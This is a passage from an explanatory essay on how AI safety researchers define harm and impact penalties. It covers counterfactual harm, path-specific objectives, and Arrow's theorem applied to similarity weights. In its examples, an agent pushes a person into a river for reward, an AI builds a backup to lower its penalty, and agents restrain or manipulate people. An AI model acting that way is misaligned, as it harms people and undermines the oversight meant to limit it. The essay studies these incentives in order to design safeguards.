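where $u(o)$ is the utility of the actual outcome and $u(o')$ is that of the alternative. They take the largest value over all the alternatives that pass the causal test. This handles Alice's theft without anyone choosing a route, but searching through every set of factors can take exponentially long in large models. Richens and colleagues object that the definition is therefore impractical for most machine learning, including their own drug model.

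The definition has difficulty when an action prevents something worse. In an example from the earlier paper, Bob's self-driving car comes upon a stationary car too late for him to react, and it swerves into a safety fence. His injury gives him a utility of 0.5. Hitting the other car would have given him 0, and the default is 1, for no injury. If we hold fixed that his car doesn't hit the stationary one, Bob would have been unhurt without the swerve, so the harm is 0.5. But if the car had driven on, the formula would also give a harm of 0.5, since Bob would have had 0 instead of the 0.5 from swerving. A car that minimised harm measured this way would be indifferent between swerving and driving on.

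Beckers and colleagues have a remedy called strict harm, which excludes cases where the alternative would actually have been worse, so the swerve scores 0 and driving on scores 0.5. They leave it out of the main formula because they think it rarely matters, but a designer of self-driving cars would presumably want to include it. Bob could still claim strict harm by adding a third option to the model, in which the car alerts him and he steers around the obstacle.

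### Failing to help and choosing a default

Suppose Alice considers giving Bob a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Bob would have been better off with the clubs, so a simple counterfactual account implies that she harmed him. Richens and colleagues avoid this conclusion by treating keeping the clubs as the default action, and Beckers and colleagues avoid it by treating Bob's utility without the clubs as the default. If Alice works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the default changes, and she harms him by keeping them.

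Richens and colleagues argue that a default utility causes problems when two people affect the same outcome. Suppose Eve won't rob Bob if he is carrying a golf club. Alice keeps her clubs instead of giving them to Bob, and Eve robs him. For the robbery to count as harm, the default utility must be higher than Bob's utility after it. But then Alice also harmed Bob by keeping her clubs, because that too caused his utility to fall below the default. A default action avoids this problem because Alice and Eve can each have their own.

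Under the causal test, someone can also be responsible for an outcome they could not have prevented. In another example, an officer doesn't swim out to a drowning soldier, and a sniper shoots the soldier dead. If the officer had gone, a different sniper would have shot the soldier. But the second sniper did not actually shoot, and if we hold that fixed, the officer would have saved the soldier. So the officer's decision not to go counts as a cause of the death, and as harm.

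Beckers and colleagues reply that measuring harm against a default action can excuse too much. If the default is no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody never counts as harming anyone. They prefer to take being cured as the default and to compare each option with every other. The last column of the table uses their definition. Its figure for no treatment follows from their assumptions, though they don't give it.

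| Option | Recovery | Harmed, default of no treatment | Harmed, default of being cured |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | 0% | 46% |
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 10% | 20% |

Treatment 2 would have saved four fifths of the 20% of patients whom treatment 1 fails to save, or 16% of all patients. Everyone treatment 2 kills counts as harmed, even those the disease would have killed anyway, because the treatment preempted the disease.

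Their objection is weaker against an agent that also values recovery. If survival has utility 1, treatment 2 scores $0.8 - 0.1\lambda$ and no treatment scores 0.5, so Richens and colleagues' agent withholds treatment 2 only if λ is above 3. But Richens and colleagues used λ values of 10 and 100 for the drug, so the objection still matters.

Statisticians have had much the same dispute over personalised medicine. Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn defend treating a patient whenever the average effect is positive, while Scott Mueller and Pearl want to give extra weight to patients who would die because of the treatment. Beckers and colleagues point out in the 2026 expanded version of their paper that Mueller and Pearl in effect take no treatment as the default action, so the same objections apply. The penalty in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also compares each action with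 a single reference action, so it seems to miss harm that a backup would have done anyway.

### Chance and harm

Some philosophers doubt that any counterfactual account of harm can work. Ben Bradley, whom Beckers and colleagues quote, calls the notion of harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and would replace it. *Counterfactuals, indeterminacy, and value* (Pitcovski and Peet, 2022) extends to harm the argument from chance that Hájek uses against ordinary counterfactuals. Suppose someone dies at 20. In most of the closest worlds where they live on, the rest of their life is good, but in a few, a freak quantum event leaves them in constant pain. So it isn't definitely true that death harmed them, and the same goes for almost any event.

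Ignoring freak worlds solves this but causes trouble when the actual world is one of them. Suppose a pill normally makes people ill, but by a freak event it cures you. Taking it was a benefit, since you would otherwise have stayed as you were. But if you hadn't taken it, we would ignore the freak event and assume the pill would have made you ill, so not taking it would have been a benefit too.

This matters less for an agent that calculates its penalty before acting. Richens and colleagues' measure averages over outcomes, so very improbable ones have little effect unless they are extremely good or bad. They also prove that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the default. Swapping the action and the default only changes the sign of that difference, so taking the pill and not taking it can't both be beneficial on balance. The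 puzzle remains if we use the measure afterwards to decide who harmed whom.

### Leaving some causal routes out of the reward

Another approach changes what the agent has a reason to influence. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the environment delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate, like a person's political beliefs. They train the agent to maximise

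$$\mathbb{E}\big[U(a, Z_{\bar a})\big]$$

where $a$ is its action and $Z_{\bar a}$ is the delicate state as it would have been under a default action. The agent's real effect on the delicate state is missing from this calculation, so it gains nothing by using that state as a means.

In their example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and earns 10. The path-specific agent calculates as if the person will stay on the path whatever the agent does, so it takes the long way. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the path-specific agent takes the short way.

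Even if someone else was about to push the person in, the agent's push adds nothing to its calculated reward. But the objective doesn't penalise side effects, so it would not stop two AIs from felling trees. It could help indirectly if designers combined it with an impact penalty and treated the existence of a backup as delicate. An AI would then calculate its penalty as if building a backup had no effect on whether one existed, so it would have no reason to build one to lower the penalty.

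Treating people's reactions as delicate would also ease Turner's trade-off, since the agent would gain nothing by restraining or manipulating them. But it would also gain nothing by asking politely. In the ice cream example, the agent has no reason to say "excuse me", because in its calculation the person never moves. The objective doesn't count failing to help as harm, but it also gives the agent no reason to help, so the agent would walk past if the person fell into the river.

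The approach still needs a default, but only for the delicate state. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to predict how that state would develop under a trusted policy. If this is too hard, designers can use a rule for how it usually changes, or assume it stays the same. For effects over more than one time step, experiments alone can't determine the quantity the agent should maximise, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions.

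Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on simulated recommendation systems, whose users became more interested in the topics they saw. Treating users' preferences as delicate slowed their drift with little loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The method therefore makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is unlikely to go wrong when nobody is trying to change it. One harmful example can show that a system lacks this property, but Farquhar and colleagues say that how to prove a system has it is an open problem.

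## Can many kinds of difference be combined into one measure?

Two outcomes can be alike in one respect and different in another. For example, a robot may leave a vase intact but push a chair across the room. Ranking worlds by overall similarity, or giving an outcome a single penalty, requires combining separate comparisons like these. A theorem about voting shows that this is difficult.

### Three doors

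Suppose a robot stayed at home, and we want to know what would have happened if it had gone out. It could have left by the front, side or back door. We compare the three worlds with ours in three respects:

| Respect | Closest | Next | Furthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long history matches ours | front | side | back |
| How well the exit fits the robot's habits | side | back | front |
| How much of the house stays as it was | back | front | side |

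An obvious method, calling one world closer than another if it is closer in most respects, can fail to pick out a closest world. By this method, the front-door world is closer than the side-door world, because it is closer in its history and in the state of the house. The side-door world is closer than the back-door world, but the back-door world is closer than the front-door world, so none of the three is closest.

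Lewis's official rule for counterfactuals doesn't require a closest world, but it also gives the wrong result here. It makes "if the robot had gone out, it would not have used the back door" true, because the side-door world is closer than the only world where the robot uses the back door. By the same reasoning, the rule makes the matching counterfactuals about the front door and the side door true, although these three doors are the only ways out of the house.

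The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this pattern in 1785. In his version, three voters rank three candidates, and a majority prefers the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. He asked how one could turn several people's rankings of some alternatives into a single ranking for society. Morreau (2010), in *It Simply Does Not Add Up*, and Kroedel and Huber, in *Counterfactual Dependence and Arrow*, independently applied his theorem to similarity, with respects in place of people and worlds in place of alternatives. In this setting, Arrow's conditions on a method of combining are:

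1. **Unrestricted domain.** The method works for every possible combination of rankings.
2. **Ordering.** It always produces a ranking of all the worlds, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
3. **Weak Pareto.** If one world is closer than another in every respect, it is closer overall.
4. **Independence.** The overall comparison of two worlds depends only on how those two compare in each respect, and not on where any third world stands.
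5. **Non-dictatorship.** There is no single respect such that whenever one world is closer in that respect, it is closer overall.

If there are at least three worlds and a finite number of respects, no method meets all five conditions. Majority comparison meets all of them except ordering.

Giving points for each place in a ranking avoids circles but violates independence. Suppose four worlds $w$, $x$, $y$ and $z$ get 4 points for being closest in some respect, 3 for coming second, 2 for third and 1 for last. In one respect the order is $w, x, y, z$, and in two others it is $x, w, y, z$. World $x$ beats $w$ by 11 points to 10. If $x$ drops to last place in the first respect, $w$ wins by 10 to 9, only because $y$ and $z$ have moved ahead of $x$. World $w$ was already ahead of $x$ in that respect, so the order of $w$ and $x$ is unchanged in all three.

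The theorem assumes that the method receives only rankings. The method may use the fact that one world is closer than another in some respect, but not how much closer. Morreau disagrees with Kroedel and Huber mainly about whether more information would help.

### Why strict priorities need a dictator

Lewis's four priorities avoid the circle. If we read them as a strict order, as Bennett suggests we might, they meet every condition except non-dictatorship. Avoiding big miracles is then the dictator, because a world without a big miracle is closer than a world with one, however the two compare otherwise.

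Kroedel and Huber use a comparison between people to argue against giving one respect of similarity strict priority over the others. If noses came first, anyone whose nose resembled Caesar's more closely than Pompey's nose did would be more like Caesar overall than Pompey was, whatever their other differences. They think that differences in other respects can always outweigh even perfect similarity in one.

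Lewis's ranking puts big miracles first. Among worlds without them, it gives the same strict priority to the size of the region of perfect match, so strict priority matters even though hardly any counterfactual invites us to imagine a big miracle. A world with even a slightly larger region of perfect match counts as closer, whatever its disadvantages lower on the list. This is why the ranking implies that Hájek's finger-clicker would have waited until midnight on New Year's Eve.

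Morreau finds a similar problem in Lewis's example of Caesar in the Korean War. If someone remarks that Caesar would have used the atom bomb, we go along by giving priority to worlds where he has modern knowledge. We might still privately think that he would also have used long-forgotten Roman weapons. But a Caesar who remembers those weapons isn't completely modern, so if modern knowledge takes strict priority, our private thought is false.

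Lewis may not have meant his priorities to be strict. In *Counterfactuals*, he warned that trying too hard for exact similarity in one respect leads to "excessive differences in some other respect". Kroedel and Huber add that his list covers only deterministic worlds and standard contexts. Even if strict priorities are right for the example of Nixon pressing the button, they may not be right for the example of kangaroos without tails.

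### Morreau's case against overall similarity

Morreau concludes that a ranking by overall similarity can be useful only if greater similarity in one respect can make up for less in another, and he argues that in general it can't. He takes an example from John Maynard Keynes, in which a book in blue morocco leather is somewhat like one in red morocco. If we change the blue book's leather to calfskin, it becomes less like the red one. In Morreau's view, we can't restore the original likeness by then changing its colour to red.

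Morreau makes the same point about measurable quantities. If someone who resembles you gains a little weight, how much closer to yours would their temperature have to be to make up for it? He finds it hard to believe that this question has even a rough answer, though he grants that whether such exchange rates exist is an empirical question that is still mostly open.

Morreau also proves that the theorem still holds if we add numerical information from a scale like Celsius, where both the zero and the size of a degree are arbitrary. With only two worlds on such a scale, we can learn only their order from the numbers, because a change of unit can turn a gap of 1 into a gap of 100. Independence requires us to compare worlds two at a time, so the extra numerical information doesn't help. He leaves open whether the theorem holds for scales with a true zero, such as mass.

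### Adding up distances

Kroedel and Huber accept that the theorem rules out methods based on rankings alone, and conclude that we need numbers. In their example, a department hires Alice purely on her publications. If she had declined, the job would have gone to the candidate whose publication record was most like hers.

| | Alice | Brenda | Charlotte | Who would have got the job? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
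| First case | 1 book, 40 articles | no book, 40 articles | 1 book, no articles | Brenda |
| Second case | 1 book, 2 articles | no book, 2 articles | 1 book, no articles | Charlotte |

In both cases, Charlotte is more like Alice in books and Brenda is more like Alice in articles. A method that used only these rankings and satisfied independence would have to give the same answer both times. Kroedel and Huber instead measure each candidate's distance from Alice in each respect, multiply it by a weight and add the results. If an article has a weight of 1 and a book a weight of $m$, Brenda's distance is $m$ in both cases, while Charlotte's is 40 in the first and 2 in the second. The sum gives the right answer both times if $m$ is any whole number from 3 to 39.

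This method satisfies numerical versions of Arrow's conditions, but using numbers would not be enough if they weren't comparable across respects. Similarly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), the economist Amartya Sen had found that measuring the strength of each person's preferences doesn't avoid an impossibility unless we can also compare strengths between people. In the hiring example, the department's standards determine how much a book counts relative to an article. It is much less obvious what would determine how much a small miracle counts relative to a cubic kilometre of perfect match.

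Kroedel and Huber believe that exchange rates exist but are vague. Suppose Jones is heavier and much hotter than you, and then gains a kilogram. It seems natural to say that he would have to become only a little cooler to be as similar to you as before. If he had gained 100 kilograms, he would have to become far cooler. It is also clearer that cooling by one degree wouldn't make up for 100 kilograms than that it wouldn't make up for one kilogram. They argue that if weight and temperature were truly incommensurable, the clarity of these judgments wouldn't vary with the amounts. They reply that the example of Keynes's books shows at most that leather is a dictator in that case.

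Their example of Jones is good evidence that we can make rough trade-offs when asked, but weaker evidence that those trade-offs reflect a fact about similarity that we didn't make up on the spot. Morreau thinks counterfactuals require such a fact. Car enthusiasts and their lawyers may decide how many original parts a rebuilt car needs to count as the same car, but we can't decide whether a match would have lit if someone had struck it.

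### Vagueness, restricted cases and mixed scales

Appealing to vagueness doesn't by itself avoid Arrow's theorem. In *Multidimensional Adjectives* (2024), D'Ambrosio and Hedden study words like "athletic", which depends on speed, agility and endurance. On their account, such a word is vague because there are several admissible ways to combine its dimensions. A comparison is definitely true if it holds on all of them, and definitely false if it holds on none. In the hiring example, suppose a book can admissibly count for anywhere from 3 to 39 articles. If Alice and Brenda had 10 articles each, it would be indefinite whether Brenda or Charlotte was more like Alice. But if Arrow's conditions all applied, there would be no admissible way to combine the dimensions. D'Ambrosio and Hedden therefore prefer either to allow more than rankings as input, or to accept that the overall comparison may be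 incomplete or contain cycles.

Another reply is that a method needn't handle every combination of rankings, because some never arise. Suppose the robot could have gone out in the morning, at noon or in the evening. The evening best matches the past, then noon, then the morning. The morning is best for the robot's battery, then noon, then the evening. The robot usually goes out at noon or slightly later, so the order by habit is noon, evening, morning. Majority comparison now gives a proper ranking of noon, evening, morning. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that this always works with an odd number of rankings if the alternatives lie along a line and each ranking has a single peak, from which closeness declines in both directions.

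The philosopher Susan Hurley defended a restriction for moral values on different grounds. A moral value, unlike a voter, can rank given alternatives in only one way, so a method for combining moral values doesn't need to cover cases where one of them ranks the same alternatives differently. The same seems true of respects of similarity. Once we have specified two worlds completely, there is only one answer to which of them matches our past for longer.

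Morreau's version of the theorem partly answers this point, because it lets the rankings concern different worlds on different occasions. The circle of doors might then arise for one antecedent and the orderly times of day for another. In later work on choosing between scientific theories, Morreau proved a variant that needs only a sufficiently rich range of combinations, not every one. Restrictions can avoid the problem for particular counterfactuals, but they are unlikely to avoid it for a general method. Kroedel and Huber point out that the problem arises again if even one counterfactual has suitably independent respects.

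Different respects may also need different kinds of scale. The size of a region of perfect match has a true zero, so one region can be twice as large as another. But perhaps we can only rank miracles by how varied they are, without saying how much more varied one is than another. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, discuss a theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya showing that plausible conditions on combining such mixed scales again can't all hold. They reject its conclusion because they think it relies on too strict a view of what we can do with a scale's numbers. They don't offer a method of their own, and suspect that no single method suits every concept.

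### Does the theorem reach impact penalties?

None of these philosophers discusses impact penalties, but Arrow's theorem doesn't seem to threaten such penalties. Selecting the closest world requires only a ranking, so it is tempting to build that ranking from other rankings. Designers of impact penalties start with numbers because they need a number to score an outcome. Relative reachability and attainable utility average many changes, and Armstrong and Levinstein's first penalty takes the largest one. Both operations use the sizes of changes, which Arrow's framework leaves out.

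Nayebi's 2025 framework has a dictator, because it ranks deference to humans strictly above its other objectives, including low impact. But the framework isn't meant to measure how alike two things are, so the objection about Caesar's nose doesn't apply.

Designers of an impact penalty can also choose how much each kind of difference counts, and can give a broken vase whatever weight makes the robot behave well. Morreau's objection to made-up similarities applies to selecting a possible world, because there is supposed to be a fact about what would have happened. It doesn't apply to a penalty, which is a tool and doesn't have to match any such fact.

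Nelson Goodman argued in 1972 that judgements of similarity depend on which properties we select and how important we think each one is, and that importance changes with context. Suppose a robot has to carry a bucket of water across a room. On the left-hand route it spills 2 litres and pushes a chair 1 metre. On the right-hand route it spills 1 litre and pushes the chair 3 metres. The right-hand route has less impact if only the water counts, but the left-hand route has less if only the chair counts. We can't say which route changes the room less until someone names the features to compare.

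Naming both features isn't enough either, because the answer then depends on the units:

| Route | Water spilled | Chair moved | Sum in litres and metres | Sum in millilitres and metres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2 litres | 1 metre | 3 | 2,001 |
| Right | 1 litre | 3 metres | 4 | 1,003 |

The left-hand route has the lower penalty in litres but the higher one in millilitres, although nothing about the room has changed. Taking the larger of the two numbers instead of their sum doesn't help, since the left-hand and right-hand penalties are then 2 and 3 in litres but 2,000 and 1,000 in millilitres. Adjusting the scaling factor β doesn't help either, because β multiplies both features equally.

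One way to remove the units is to divide each change by the largest change possible. If the bucket holds 10 litres and the chair can move at most 5 metres, the left-hand route scores 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 and the right-hand route scores 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7. If the bucket holds only 2 litres, the scores are 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 and 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, so the order reverses even though each route spills the same amount of water and moves the chair the same distance as before. As with the points system, the comparison of two outcomes depends on what else could have happened, in this case how much water the robot could have spilled.

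Multiplying the changes gives a ranking that doesn't depend on the units, because both features have a true zero. The products are 2 and 3 in litres and 2,000 and 3,000 in millilitres, so the left-hand route has less impact either way. But the product is zero whenever one feature stays the same, so a robot that left the chair alone could flood the house without any penalty.

Ability-based measures don't use physical units such as litres and metres, but they still contain weights. With attainable utility, doubling one of the reward functions doubles its influence on the penalty. With relative reachability, every state counts equally, so a feature has more influence if the designers divide it into more states.

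A rough weight is often enough. If spilling a litre of water counts as much as moving the chair $k$ metres, the penalties are $2k + 1$ for the left-hand route and $k + 3$ for the right. The left-hand route is better whenever $k$ is below 2, so designers who are sure that spilling a litre matters less than moving the chair 2 metres don't need an exact value of $k$ to choose between these routes. If some acceptable weights favour one route and some favour the other, the robot could ask someone.

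### Where should the weights come from?

Whether a litre of spilled water is worse than a displaced chair seems to depend on what people value. *Distance Functions are Hard* suggests that the same is true of any useful distance measure. If so, defining one would be about as hard as aligning an AI's values with ours.

One commenter on *Distance Functions are Hard* proposes a test in which there is a separate AI for every possible goal. Almost all of these AIs might be able to agree on a single metric that each could use in its thinking with negligible disadvantage, though they could never agree on a goal. Another commenter replies that "almost all" requires some way of weighting goals, and that such a weighting is itself a set of values. Someone else doubts that we should look for one best metric at all, because a traveller sometimes needs the distance by air and sometimes the travel time,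 and neither is the true distance.

Other commenters point to machine learning, where engineers have built successful face-recognition systems that learn a distance between pictures, so people don't have to write one by hand. Learning the distance doesn't make it free of values, because the training examples determine which differences matter. The system should treat two photographs of one person in different light as close, but not photographs of identical twins.

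Yudkowsky is more hopeful about low impact. On Arbital, he accepts that deciding which variables in the world are important requires human values. But he hopes that an AI could learn to disturb fewer variables of any kind with a manageable amount of training, even if nobody found an exact definition of low impact. A list of forbidden effects would lack this simple core, and it would be incomplete as soon as the AI learned to affect something its designers hadn't thought of.

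Goodman's point is a problem for this hope, because the number of variables an AI disturbs depends on how we divide the world into variables. Arbital adds that if an AI needs human values to distinguish the good consequences of a cancer cure from the harmful ones, low impact loses the simplicity that made it attractive. As a fallback, Arbital suggests that people approve a limited number of good consequences and let the AI minimise its other effects. The AI would then still need some human values, but perhaps far fewer than a complete account would contain.

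Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubted in 2019 that an impact penalty could be objective, safe and useful at once. By "objective" he meant that it doesn't depend on human values, by "safe" that it prevents every catastrophe, and by "useful" that the AI can still do worthwhile things. He thought researchers were aiming for the first two and had said little about the third. These goals conflict when designers choose weights. If designers don't know which changes matter, they can be safe only by giving every change a large weight, which stops the robot from carrying the bucket. To let the robot do useful work, they have to lower some weights, but without human values they have no basis for deciding which.

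Krakovna gives up objectivity in this sense, arguing that an impact penalty may depend on human values as long as designing it is easier than teaching an AI everything people value. A penalty that ignores human values could easily measure the wrong things. For example, if designers chose the reward functions for attainable utility at random, most of the functions would reward particular arrangements of air molecules. Designers could instead choose functions that cover a broad sample of what people care about and rely on the AI to generalise.

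They could also learn the weights from what people have already done. Krakovna's example is a method called RLSP, which infers what people care about from the initial state of the agent's environment. An unbroken vase in the middle of a busy room suggests that people have been careful to walk around it, so the agent can give vases a large weight and footprints on the carpet a small one. This works best for things that people have had the chance to protect or neglect. The state of a room gives very little evidence of how much its owners would mind self-replicating paint, because they have never had to deal with it.
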